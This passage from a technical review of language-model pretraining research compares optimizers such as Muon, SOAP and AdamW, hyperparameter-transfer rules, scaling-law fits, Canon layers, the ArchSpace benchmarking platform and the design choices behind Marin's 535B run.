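Wen's group reported each speedup as a compute multiplier, meaning how many times as many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, which they estimated from a curve fitted to AdamW's losses at each model size. At 520M parameters, doubling AdamW's tokens to 160 per parameter lowered its loss by only 0.045, so Muon's lead of 0.013, though small, is equivalent to training AdamW on at least 1.2 times as many tokens.

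No optimizer had a speedup above 1.4. The matrix optimizers averaged about 1.3 on models up to 520M parameters, but at 1.2B Muon and SOAP both fell to about 1.1. NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW, did equally well at that size. Benchmark scores at 1.2B also no longer showed a gain. With 160 tokens per parameter, AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten tasks and Muon 67.0%.

Wen's group then fitted a scaling law to the AdamW and Muon runs. It predicted that a 7B model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have a slightly higher loss with Muon than with AdamW, by 0.002 according to the published coefficients. This is very weak evidence that AdamW is better at 7B, because the fits have typical errors of 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, and 7B is nearly six times the size of the largest model in those runs.

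They also found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls. So unfinished runs are unreliable for ranking optimizers, although they ranked datasets well in DataDecide.

### A benchmark with different winners

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models with up to 720M parameters on FineWeb. Their best optimizers at 720M were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in AdamW's updates. Unlike Muon, neither updates matrices as a whole. Wen's group didn't test AdEMAMix, but they found Muon clearly better than MARS.

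Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, since small batches should favour optimizers that average noise away. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs, on 124M models, used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen's group used at least 400,000. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Semenov's 720M runs used batches of a million tokens and MARS still did much better than Muon.

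Differences in tuning probably explain some of the rest. For their larger models, Semenov's group mostly relied on what they had learned from smaller ones and used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002. Wen's group searched more widely at 520M parameters and usually found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. When using Muon, they also tuned a separate learning rate for the layer that turns tokens into vectors.

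An optimizer's name can also refer to more than one method. Semenov's group tested the original Muon, which applies no weight decay to the weight matrices, and a later version that does. The later version was much better at every model size they tried, so researchers who compare against "Muon" have to specify which version they used.

In *OmniOpt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found no overall winner in a broader benchmark covering models from 60M to 1B parameters, four architectures, and sequences from 256 to 32,000 tokens. Rankings changed with model size and sequence length. Optimizers that save memory by compressing their running averages did well on short sequences but much worse on long ones. Matrix optimizers were the most robust across architectures but took considerably longer per step. Li's group also separated Muon into its component operations, tested them at 350M parameters,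 and repeated the tests at other sizes and on other architectures. The repeated tests matter to anyone refining Muon, because two changes that each help on one model may not help together on another.

### Carrying settings from 190M to 1.4B

Most researchers can't tune a large model thoroughly, so they tune a small one and use a rule to transfer the settings. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested whether the choice of rule explains why the gains shrink in larger models. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a 190M-parameter model, then trained models of 380M, 640M and 1.4B parameters on FineWeb, using 20 tokens per parameter. All four models have 32 layers and differ only in width, which triples from the smallest to the largest.

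They set the learning rate using the maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules that keeps the effect of one training step on each layer's output about the same at every width. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if every weight moves by a fixed amount, a layer with three times as many inputs changes its output by about three times as much. AdamW moves weights by roughly fixed amounts, so its hidden-layer learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/width. Muon limits the size of its update to the matrix as a whole, so its hidden-layer learning rate can stay the same at every width.

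Qiu's group found that weight decay should also change with width. For all the optimizers they tested, the fraction of each weight removed per step should fall as 1/width. Most training software multiplies the weight decay setting by the learning rate, so with AdamW, whose learning rate shrinks as the model gets wider, the removed fraction shrinks automatically. Muon's learning rate doesn't shrink, so the same setting removes too much from a wide model.

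Under both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 over AdamW from 190M to 1.4B parameters. With the same learning rate and weight decay at every size, the speedup quickly disappeared as the models grew. When Qiu's group scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay in proportion to 1/width, which works well for AdamW, the speedup at 1.4B fell below 1.1.

They also checked whether the rules had found good settings for the larger models. Halving or doubling the learning rate or the weight decay either raised the loss or changed it by less than 0.1%, which is about the difference between identical runs. An error of that size is small compared with the gap between the optimizers on the 190M model, where Muon's loss was 1.8% lower than AdamW's. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, the low end of published estimates, AdamW would need about 1.4 times the compute to match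 Muon.

The experiments covered only a threefold range of widths, and the best learning rates drifted slowly downwards as the models grew, which Qiu's group take as a sign that the rule may break down at larger scales. The speedups also leave out the optimizer's own computation. On this data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was about 9.6 for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon, rather than 20, so an optimizer that learns more from each token also works best with a slightly larger model.

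### Does the method lose its gain, or does the tuning?

Wen's group and Qiu's group used similar architectures and nearly the same model sizes, but measured speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 respectively at their largest sizes. Wen's group tuned separately at every size up to 520M, so their result can't come from simply copying settings between sizes. Their 1.2B result is weaker because they chose its settings with a formula that they checked at that size for AdamW but not for Muon.

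For Muon, they treated only the learning rate as changing with scale and carried the weight decay over unchanged. They considered a setting stable if a single value stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss at every scale they tested. On AdamW's curve at 520M and 160 tokens per parameter, a loss difference of 0.0064 corresponds to about 10% more tokens, as large as the whole speedup they report at 1.2B. A weight decay slightly too high for the wider model could therefore have removed much of Muon's gain.

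This suggests that much of the decline comes from tuning but doesn't prove it, because the two studies also differ in dataset, batch size and token budget. Retraining Wen's 1.2B Muon model with several weight decays would test this directly. Four such runs at 20 tokens per parameter would use about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a quarter of what one 1.7B open-sci-ref run on 300 billion tokens uses.

For someone choosing an optimizer, the scaling rule is part of the method. Muon with the wrong weight decay rule loses its advantage at 1.4B, and a developer who uses that rule and can't retune at full scale will get the same result. A paper proposing an optimizer should therefore include its rules for larger models and test them as Qiu's group did. At 1.4B parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, this takes ten runs, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, to cover the transferred settings and four variations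 for both the new optimizer and AdamW.

The same reasoning applies to the AdamW runs in public suites. The 0.13B open-sci-ref model uses the same learning rate as the 1.3B model, which is four times as wide. μP would give the smaller model four times that rate in its hidden layers, and the OLMo ladder's rule would give it about twice that rate. Both rules suggest that this baseline is a weak test for a new optimizer until someone has tuned it.

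### One scaling law for several optimizers

Another way to predict which optimizer will perform best at scale is to fit Hoffmann's formula to each one and compare the curves. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan et al., 2026) showed that such fits are unstable, based on over 250 training runs with AdamW, Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and Scion, a relative of Muon. The models had 50M to 1.5B parameters and were trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

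They fitted the formula separately for each optimizer, then refitted it with each run left out in turn. AdamW's coefficient A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, and Shampoo's B was 96 with a standard deviation of 973. The predicted losses hardly changed, because the parameters compensate for each other. For example, raising the exponent α from 0.40 to 0.45 and multiplying A by 2.65 leaves the term A/N^α unchanged at 300M parameters and changes it by less than 10% at 50M and 1.5B. A small shift in E can offset part of the remaining difference. Comparing exponents between optimizers therefore means very little, even when both curves fit well.

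Their alternative is a single formula for all the optimizers:

L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E.

They fit A, B, E and the two exponents to the AdamW runs, keep them fixed, and then fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each of the other optimizers. A ρ_D of 2 means that the optimizer gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two. A ρ_N below 1 means that the model behaves as if it were slightly smaller. The fitted ρ_N was between 0.95 and 1.02 in every case, so nearly all the difference between optimizers was in ρ_D:

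| Optimizer | ρ_D, OLMo-style models on ClimbMix | ρ_D, Llama-style models on FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

ρ_D is not the whole speedup, because even a small loss in ρ_N matters at large token budgets. In the fit for 300M OLMo-style models with 200 tokens per parameter, Muon's ρ_N of 0.96 cancels about a third of its benefit from ρ_D.

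When Volkova and colleagues fitted both versions to models below 1B parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5B, the shared formula had less than half the error of the separate fits. But it fits the OLMo-style runs much less closely than the separate fits do, with errors 16 to 27 times larger for the four newer optimizers. If these are mean squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, as the fitting method implies, the shared formula is typically off by about 1.7%, nearly as much as Muon's lead over AdamW in Qiu's 190M runs.

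The formula also assumes that ρ_D is the same at every scale, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a token advantage shrinks as models grow, which Wen's group and Qiu's disagree on. It is more useful for planning runs within the range of the data.

An optimizer can also save tokens without saving as much time. Volkova's group repeated the fit for the OLMo-style models using running time on eight H100 chips instead of tokens. SOAP's factor fell from 2.57 to 1.44 and Muon's from 2.08 to 1.01, though Muon's ρ_N rose to 1.22. Wen's group cites work that puts the extra time per step below 10% with careful programming, so part of the slowdown may come from the software.

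### Rankings at different token budgets

Most of these comparisons use at most 200 tokens per parameter, while developers often train small models on thousands. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, compared AdamW, Muon, SOAP and ADANA on models of 51M, 124M and 253M parameters. The longest runs, on the 51M model, used 256 times the compute-optimal budget, or about 5,100 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for every combination of optimizer, model size and budget.

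ADANA differs from the other optimizers in how long past gradients continue to influence its updates, which Everett and Qiu call its memory. In AdamW and Muon, a constant β sets the memory to roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, or 50 steps when β is 0.98. ADANA's memory grows during training, which helps it pick up weak but persistent signals in the gradient that become more important late in a long run.

Muon and SOAP led at short budgets, and Muon's advantage over AdamW in tokens stayed roughly constant as the budget grew. ADANA started well behind both but gained steadily on AdamW. On the 51M model, it overtook Muon and came close to SOAP at the longest budgets. Someone who tested it only at 20 tokens per parameter would have rejected it.

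The best settings for the older optimizers also changed with the budget. As the budget rose from 20 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, AdamW's best memory grew from 20 steps to 1,280, and Muon's from 20 to 640. The best weight decay rose with the square root of the budget, and the best learning rate was lower when memory was longer. For all four optimizers, linear learning rate decay worked better at the shortest budget, and cosine decay worked better at 8 and 32 times that budget.

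These changes can create false rankings. In Semenov and colleagues' 720M runs, SOAP beat AdamW at the compute-optimal budget but fell behind in longer runs. They had tuned near the shorter budget and kept those settings for the longer runs, so SOAP may have fallen behind partly because the settings no longer suited it. Poorly tuned settings don't seem to fully explain ADANA's gain over AdamW, because the gain remained when Everett and Qiu retuned AdamW's memory and learning rate at every budget.

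Wen's group had seen a smaller change of the same kind. They report that SOAP and Kron overtake Muon at 160 tokens per parameter. But SOAP's largest lead over Muon in their published losses at that budget is 0.002, less than the 0.003 they required before accepting a new setting. The evidence is stronger at 320 tokens per parameter, where SOAP beat Muon on both the 130M and 300M models. Everett and Qiu also cite later tests of standard Muon and Hyperball, the Muon variant in Marin's Delphi recipe. From 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, Muon's speedup stayed near 1.1 while Hyperball's rose from 1.2 to 1.3.

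Everett and Qiu used one batch size, and only their 51M model went beyond 32 times the compute-optimal budget. Olmicro's models get 2,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times the compute-optimal budget, and are up to 50 times larger than the 51M model. Anyone planning to train a small model that heavily should compare optimizers on at least one budget close to the planned one, and retune the memory and weight decay there for both the new optimizer and AdamW.

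## Testing a new architecture

A new architecture is harder to test fairly than a new optimizer, because it can change the number of parameters, the compute per token and the best training settings at once. Academic groups usually run such tests on models with about a billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. A test at that scale can miss a real gain even when the researcher has tuned every model carefully.

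### A gain that a small test missed

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, even from one token to the next. A Canon layer adds a shortcut between nearby tokens. For each number in a token's internal representation, it computes a learned weighted sum of the same number at that token and the three before it, and adds the sum to that number. Canon layers can be placed at up to four points in each transformer layer, and using all four adds only about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

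*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes two rounds of testing. The first compared architectures at 1.3B parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama. With every model carefully tuned, most designs scored about the same, and the gain from Canon was generally smaller than the variation between seeds, a result that would have led many researchers to drop the idea.

The second round consisted of 64 training runs of models with 1.3B to 8B parameters, nearly all on a trillion tokens. Sixteen runs compared Meta's Llama design with and without Canon layers. The other 48 tested three linear models, which replace attention with a recurrent layer.

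All 64 runs used Nemotron-CC-HQ. The two models in each pair, one with Canon and one without, also had the same data order, seed, tokenizer, depth, width, training software and evaluation set-up. Allen-Zhu first searched a wide range of learning rates for each model, then ran the full training at the best two or three. One 8B run took about 40,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips and cost roughly $100,000, so he used the extra runs to vary the learning rate instead of repeating seeds. He scored the models right after pretraining so that later training stages couldn't add other differences.

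The plain Llama was a strong baseline. Nvidia had also trained an 8B transformer on a trillion tokens of the same dataset, and reported an average of 60.1 over ten benchmarks. Allen-Zhu's plain 8B Llama averaged about 62.6 on those ten, and his version with Canon about 63.6. Comparing the Canon model with Nvidia's published score would have shown a gain of about 3.5 points, but about 2.5 of those came from the rest of the recipe or the evaluation.

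These are the results for the Llama models. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks, and each benchmark score is the better of two learning rates:

| Model and token budget | Plain Llama | With Canon | Gain | Gain on MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1T | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1.3B, 2T | 57.7 | 58.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 3B, 1T | 62.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 32% |
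| 8B, 1T | 66.9 | 67.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 28% |

The Canon model did better than the plain model in all eight pairs of runs with the same size, token budget and learning rate. If Canon made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries. In each of the four settings, even the worse Canon run beat the better plain one. This consistency is more convincing than the size of the gain, since a difference of about 1 point between two single runs would normally mean little.

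To calculate the tokens saved, Allen-Zhu took the plain model's final MMLU score and found the point in training where the Canon model first reached it. At 8B, this was after 72% of the tokens, a compute multiplier of about 1.4. MMLU scores jump by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so a lucky checkpoint could make the saving look too large, but smoothing the curves changed the 8B saving only slightly, to between 25% and 28%. The learning rate schedule probably makes the saving look too small, because the Canon model reached the target while its learning rate was still falling, and a run planned to stop there would probably have scored higher. The estimates at 1.3B are much rougher. Moving the target score by a point changes the estimated saving for a trillion tokens to anywhere from 21% to 46%.

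A simple implementation of Canon also added about 13% to the step time, which reduces the time saving at 8B to about 18%. Allen-Zhu later merged the Canon operations with neighbouring ones and measured an overhead of 2% to 3% on a 4B model.

The 64 runs don't show how much of the gain came from the Canon layers and how much from a change in rotary position encoding, which tells attention how far apart tokens are. The Canon models used this encoding on only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, while the plain models used it on all of them. It is also unclear why the first round missed the gain, because the second round had both a better dataset and at least ten times as many tokens. Training the 1.3B models on 100 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ, with several seeds, would show whether better data alone was enough. Each run would take about 700 GPU-hours.

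### Crediting the right component

Matching the total parameters of linear models is not enough for a fair comparison, because the models differ in many other ways. Gated linear attention (GLA) keeps a fixed-size memory and fades it slightly at each token before adding new information. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) reads what its memory already holds for the new token and writes only the correction. By default, GDN also devotes a 50% larger share of its parameters to the recurrent layer than GLA does, and it has a larger memory. A comparison that matched only total parameters would attribute the effects of these extra resources to GDN's update rule.

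Allen-Zhu therefore gave GLA, GDN and a third linear model, Mamba2, the same split of parameters between recurrent and feed-forward layers, the same memory size, and the same sequence length, batch size and number of steps. He also replaced a costly component of GLA and GDN with a much smaller one and spent the saved parameters on the rest of the layer. He calls the improved versions GLA5 and GDN2. Their averages over the 13 benchmarks were:

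| Model size | GLA5 | GDN2 | GLA5 with Canon | GDN2 with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3B | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8B | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Without Canon, GDN2 leads at every size, but the lead disappears once both models have it. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of GDN's more elaborate update rule only helps the model use the last few tokens, which Canon does directly. The baseline for testing a complicated component should therefore include the simplest component that could do the same job.

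The gain from Canon shrinks with model size here, from 2.8 points for GLA5 at 1.3B to 0.4 at 8B. The tokens saved for GLA5 also fall, from 62% to 24%. The saving for Llama does not decline, but three sizes are too few to predict what would happen at 70B.

### Skills that benchmark averages miss

The best linear models beat Llama on the 13-benchmark average, even when Llama has Canon. Allen-Zhu then tested the models on a simple retrieval task. Each prompt contained five people's birth years, mixed in with unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model had to give the first person's birth year. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 8B Llama with Canon answered correctly 98% of the time, and GDN2 with Canon 68%. GDN2 had the higher benchmark average in the same pair of runs, 67.9 against 67.1. Most of the 13 benchmarks test knowledge stored in the parameters, so the average barely reflects this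 weakness.

A harder task gives three people's birth years, then pairs each of them with a new person born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people without writing out its reasoning. Guessing among the three years scores 33%, and almost every model stayed near that level. The 8B Llamas reached about 50%, but only when the prompt contained no unrelated text. The task can't rank architectures that all score at chance, and a larger test would cost far more than most groups can afford.

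For this reason, Allen-Zhu argues that small synthetic tasks distinguish between architectures better than standard benchmarks do. In what he calls a synthetic playground, researchers generate training text that contains enough examples of one skill for a small model to learn it, then test the model on new examples. Differences in how well architectures learn the skill appear in models with fewer than 100M parameters. A run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 7,000 to train a 1.3B model on a trillion tokens of web text. The idea for Canon layers came from these experiments.

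An architecture could be good at learning an artificial task without being any better at learning from ordinary text, so results on small tasks have to be checked against large runs. The 64 runs were such a check. They matched the playground's predictions that Canon would improve transformers, that GLA with Canon would match GDN, and that linear models would be poor at retrieval. They couldn't test the prediction that linear models would learn multi-step retrieval more slowly, because none of the models reliably learned even two steps. Allen-Zhu sees this as a limitation of the large runs, but a sceptic could reply that a difference that never appears in ordinary pretraining may not matter to people who train models.

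The check also covers too few designs to show how often the playground's results hold in larger models. Allen-Zhu mainly scaled up ideas that had done well in the playground, and he designed both its tasks and the layer. Measuring the playground's reliability would also require training some of the rejected designs at 1.3B parameters or more, as DataDecide did with datasets.

### ArchSpace's five compute budgets

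Few groups can do experiments on the scale of the 64 runs. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that needs less compute, in which contributors train small models at several compute budgets and compare their loss curves. ArchSpace is also a public platform for recording these experiments. It opened in November 2026 with two baselines, built on the architectures of Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Both use full attention in every fourth layer and a method that needs less compute in the other three. Olmo 3 limits attention in those layers to the last 4,096 tokens, while Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet.

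Phase I covers five budgets: 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. All runs use the same text and tokenizer, and their validation loss is an average over eleven kinds of text. Wang and colleagues count the compute of attention in addition to 6ND.

Contributors choose one of three settings, which differ in how much they retune for the new architecture. The compute figures here assume the suggested grid sizes and no sharing of work between runs:

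| Setting | What the contributor searches | Runs | Total compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: one run per budget with the baseline's best settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | Four to six model sizes per budget | 20–30 | 5.8–8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | Model size, learning rate and batch size | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4 × 10²² |

Setting 1 takes about a twentieth of the compute of one 1.7B open-sci-ref run on 300 billion tokens, while Setting 3 takes three to four and a half times the compute of that run. Setting 1 favours the baseline, because the new architecture has to use a learning rate chosen for another model. A win under Setting 1 is good evidence for the new architecture, but a loss may only mean that the hyperparameters were wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend Setting 1 for architectures similar to the baseline. For a design that replaces attention altogether, only Setting 3 gives both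 models the same hyperparameter search.

Wang and colleagues ran a Setting 3 search for each baseline. The lowest losses they found at each budget were:

| Budget (FLOPs) | Qwen3.5 | Olmo 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.474 | 3.517 | 0.043 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.255 | 3.298 | 0.042 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.035 | 3.084 | 0.049 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.877 | 2.908 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.713 | 2.747 | 0.034 |

Qwen3.5's architecture has the lowest loss at every compute budget. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.3, so a gap of 0.034 is equivalent to using about 1.3 times as much compute.

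### The loss formula, term by term

Under Setting 1 there are only five points to fit, so the formula has three constants: L = E + a/C^c. E is again the lowest loss the formula allows, and C is the training compute. The fuller searches also vary model size, learning rate and batch size, and Wang and colleagues describe them with a sum of two parts:

L = L\*(M, D) + ΔL.

L\* is the loss with the best learning rate and batch size, for a model that uses M FLOPs per token on D tokens:

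L\* = E + (A/M^α + B/D^β)^γ.

A/M^α and B/D^β are the model and data terms of Hoffmann's formula, with M in place of the number of parameters. The exponent γ is new. If γ is 1, the formula is Hoffmann's, and the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on the number of tokens. The fitted values were 0.51 for Qwen3.5 and 0.40 for Olmo 3, so a larger model lowers the loss more when there are more tokens, and more tokens lower it more when the model is larger. For example, if γ is 0.5 and both terms are 0.5, the loss is 1 above E. Halving the model term then lowers the loss by 0.13, or by 0.16 if the data term has already halved. Fixing γ at 1 raised the average error on the best runs from 0.13% to 0.48% for Qwen3.5 and from 0.11% to 0.62% for Olmo 3.

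ΔL is the extra loss from a poor learning rate or batch size:

ΔL = 2h[cosh(x − y/2) − 1] + 2hρ[cosh(y) − 1].

Here x is the logarithm of the ratio of the learning rate to its best value, and y is the same for the batch size. The function cosh equals 1 at zero and rises equally on both sides, so ΔL is zero when both settings are at their best. The first term measures the error in the learning rate for the chosen batch size. The y/2 means that the best learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples. The second term is the loss that remains when the batch size is wrong but the learning rate is the best one for that batch size. The constant h sets how sharply the loss rises, and ρ sets how much the batch size matters compared with the learning rate. Wang and colleagues also fitted power laws in M and D for h and for the best learning rate and batch size.

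Across all the fitting runs, the average error was 0.25% for Qwen3.5 and 0.27% for Olmo 3. Wang and colleagues then froze the constants and trained two larger models of each architecture, with up to ten times the largest budget used for fitting. The average error on these four models was 0.32%.

The best learning rate was much harder to predict. The formula's values differed from the best rates in the search by an average of 35% for Qwen3.5 and 23% for Olmo 3. Part of that error comes from the coarse grid, in which neighbouring rates were often a factor of two apart. The error also has little effect near the optimum, where the loss is nearly flat. With the fitted constants for Qwen3.5 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, a learning rate 35% above the optimum adds only 0.001 to the loss, and one at double the optimum adds 0.006.

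An error of 0.3% is small for a loss prediction but still too large for some comparisons. The fitted formulas predict almost equal losses at 10²¹ FLOPs, 2.471 for Qwen3.5 and 2.473 for Olmo 3. But the largest Qwen3.5 test run had a loss 0.008 below its prediction, and the largest Olmo 3 run was 0.012 above. With similar errors at 10²¹ FLOPs, the gap would be about 0.02, and Qwen3.5's compute multiplier would be about 1.2 rather than 1.0. When using the ladders to choose between two architectures, it is safer to train at least one larger model of each than to rely on extrapolating the fitted curves.

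### Phase II and the end of the learning rate schedule

An architecture that does well in Phase I moves on to Phase II, where 1B models train on about 150 billion tokens in sequences of 8,000 tokens, then on about 10 billion in sequences of 64,000. The models get 130 to 160 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 14 in the longest Phase I runs at that size, so Phase II tests whether the gain persists under overtraining. Phase II also adds benchmarks, including RULER, a set of synthetic tests of retrieval and tracing in long texts. RULER could expose the kind of weakness that Allen-Zhu found in linear models.

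The Phase I formula is less reliable in this range. It overestimated the loss of every Qwen3.5 run, by 1% on average. The best learning rate was 0.003, about 3.6 times the formula's recommended rate for the same batch size.

Wang and colleagues identified the best learning rate only because they let every run finish. They trained the 1B Qwen3.5 model eleven times with different learning rates and batch sizes. All runs used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, with the cooldown over the last 20% of steps. Just before the cooldown, the run with a learning rate of 0.0008 and a batch of 4 million tokens had the lowest loss, and the run with 0.003 and the same batch size ranked eighth. By the end, the 0.003 run had the lowest loss, 2.488, and the 0.0008 run had the highest, 2.512.

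The usual explanation is that a high learning rate makes the parameters overshoot back and forth across a low point in the loss. This keeps the loss high even if training has reached a region with a lower minimum. When the rate falls, the overshooting stops and the loss drops, generally by more in runs with higher peak rates. In the eleven runs, the drop ranged from 0.09 to 0.18, several times the gap between the best and worst final losses.

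If one architecture works best at a higher learning rate than another, comparing them before the learning rate has come down can reverse their ranking. Researchers should therefore compare only finished runs and be wary of papers whose loss curves stop before then.

Phase II results that show no difference also need careful reading. Phase II pretraining uses about 10²¹ FLOPs, only slightly more than the 1.3B runs on 100 billion tokens that failed to show Canon's gain. Many of the benchmark scores are close to chance until the second stage. On ARC with lettered options, Qwen3.5 scored 26.5% after pretraining and 67.2% after the second stage's extra 10 billion tokens. Loss is more sensitive at this scale, so an improvement in loss that doesn't appear in the benchmarks may still be real.

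The two baselines also differ after Phase II, when Qwen3.5 averages 46.3 on the main benchmarks and Olmo 3 averages 40.5. But Wang and colleagues tuned the recipe on Qwen3.5 and reused it for Olmo 3, which also used 16% less compute, so the gap doesn't measure the architectures alone. Their search for the recipe took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, and a single run with the finished recipe takes less than a tenth of that.

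### Keeping a record of failed trials

A published architecture usually comes with only the experiments that worked, so readers can't tell how many versions its makers tried or how much of its lead is luck. Allen-Zhu, for example, found GLA5 and GDN2 stronger than the original designs in small tests and in partial runs at 1B to 3B, but he did not publish those runs. Developing the two designs and the matching rules took about a million GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 64 runs he reported.

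ArchSpace asks contributors to document this history. A contributor first opens a public proposal that states the change, the reason for it, the baseline and the testing plan, so others can object before anyone uses compute on it. After the experiments, the contributor submits the code, configurations, checkpoints, logs and scores, along with any failed trials and the choices made during the search. Reviewers check that the code matches the proposal and that the results support the conclusion. If they accept the submission, it becomes part of ArchSpace, and the new architecture can serve as a baseline for later proposals.

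The early proposal helps most, because it fixes the baseline and the plan before the results are known. The list of failures may be incomplete, since reviewers can't see runs that the contributor didn't upload. ArchSpace is also too new to show whether researchers will go through this process. Its launch paper presents the baselines but no outside proposal that has passed both phases.

### How Marin chose its architecture

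The Marin team, for example, made these choices for a single large run, its 535B model. The team received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on 15 July 2026 and wanted the best possible model by December. Dial explains that each design's speed on those chips mattered more than its theoretical efficiency. Every week, the team asked whether spending another week making the software faster would give a better final model than starting the run right away.

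The team also favoured designs it had already trained. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs, one of 129B parameters on a trillion tokens and one of 67B on 10 trillion, had finished without a sudden spike in the loss. That evidence of stability wouldn't have applied to a very different architecture, so the team would adopt one only for a larger benefit. This policy makes sense for a run that can't be repeated, but it will also rule out some changes that would have helped.

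Small runs were most useful for finding faults. Marin's optimizer, Hyperball, limits the size of the weight matrices, and the team at first applied it to the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. This looked fine at the planned learning rate. The team then raised the embedding's rate in a small model that used 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and watched the size of its gradients:

| Embedding learning rate | Largest gradient spike, relative to the median |
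|---|---|
| Planned rate | 6 times |
| 1.2 times the planned rate | 60 times |
| 1.4 times the planned rate | 700 times |

The spikes also grew as training went on, so a run with a learning rate only slightly too high could have become unstable. The team therefore went back to ordinary Adam for the embedding. Testing at a learning rate slightly above the planned one takes little compute and can reveal a weakness that a test at the planned rate would miss.

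Other tests led the team to keep the logit z-loss, which it had considered dropping. This small penalty stops the model's raw output scores from growing too large. Without it, the loss blew up in models trained on many tokens per parameter. Hyperball limited the output matrix, but a scaling factor just before that matrix kept growing and made the scores grow too. Allen-Zhu's 8B models trained stably without the penalty, but they used a different optimizer and only about 125 tokens per parameter, against about 780 per active parameter for Marin's model. A short test at the compute-optimal ratio could easily have led Marin to remove a penalty that its long run needed.

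The team set learning rates with a formula fitted to earlier runs. For the parameters that use Adam, the rate is

0.0876 × tokens^−0.346 × width^−0.345 × √(tokens per batch),

and the rate for most matrices is 13/3 times that. At 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens, this gives about 0.0008 and 0.0033. ArchSpace's formula also raises the rate with the square root of the batch size, but Wang and colleagues took that exponent of 0.5 from theory. When they fitted it to their runs instead, it came out at 0.51 for Olmo 3 and 0.77 for Qwen3.5. The two formulas nearly agree on the effect of longer training. If the batch size stays fixed, ArchSpace's formulas lower the rate as tokens to the power −0.39 for Qwen3.5 and −0.38 for Olmo 3, close to Marin's −0.35. Two groups working with different data and architectures got similar exponents for training length, so these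 are a sensible starting point for anyone using a Muon-type optimizer.

Marin's final design also includes short convolutions over four tokens, which resemble Canon layers. They act on the attention keys and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Allen-Zhu notes that Inkling, an open model with 975B parameters, uses similar convolutions, so other developers expected a benefit from them. Measuring the size of that benefit would take a second 535B run without the convolutions, and nobody is likely to pay for one.

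Outsiders can read how the team reached its decisions. Hall reports that Marin documented the whole run on GitHub, including the architecture and the data, and Dial links the faults to the public discussions where the team worked them out. Someone planning a similar model can look up why the embedding uses a different optimizer from the other matrices, and repeat the small test behind that choice before copying it.

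## Predicting large runs from small ones

To choose between two recipes, a researcher needs small runs that rank them correctly. Before a large run that will take months, the researcher also wants to know what loss to expect, because a run that drifts from its expected curve is probably faulty. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so a scaling law fitted to small runs can predict the loss of a larger run before anyone trains it.

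### Fitting a curve and extending it

The researcher first picks a few compute budgets. At each one, they train several models that use the same compute but split it differently between model size and tokens. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats this split as the central question that scaling laws answer. A forecast depends on it too, since it assumes that the large run will use the best split. In this invented example, the model size in each cell stands next to the loss:

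| Compute (FLOPs) | Half the best size | Best size | Twice the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 45M: 3.47 | 90M: 3.44 | 180M: 3.48 |
| 10¹⁹ | 145M: 2.98 | 290M: 2.96 | 580M: 2.99 |
| 10²⁰ | 450M: 2.66 | 900M: 2.64 | 1.8B: 2.65 |

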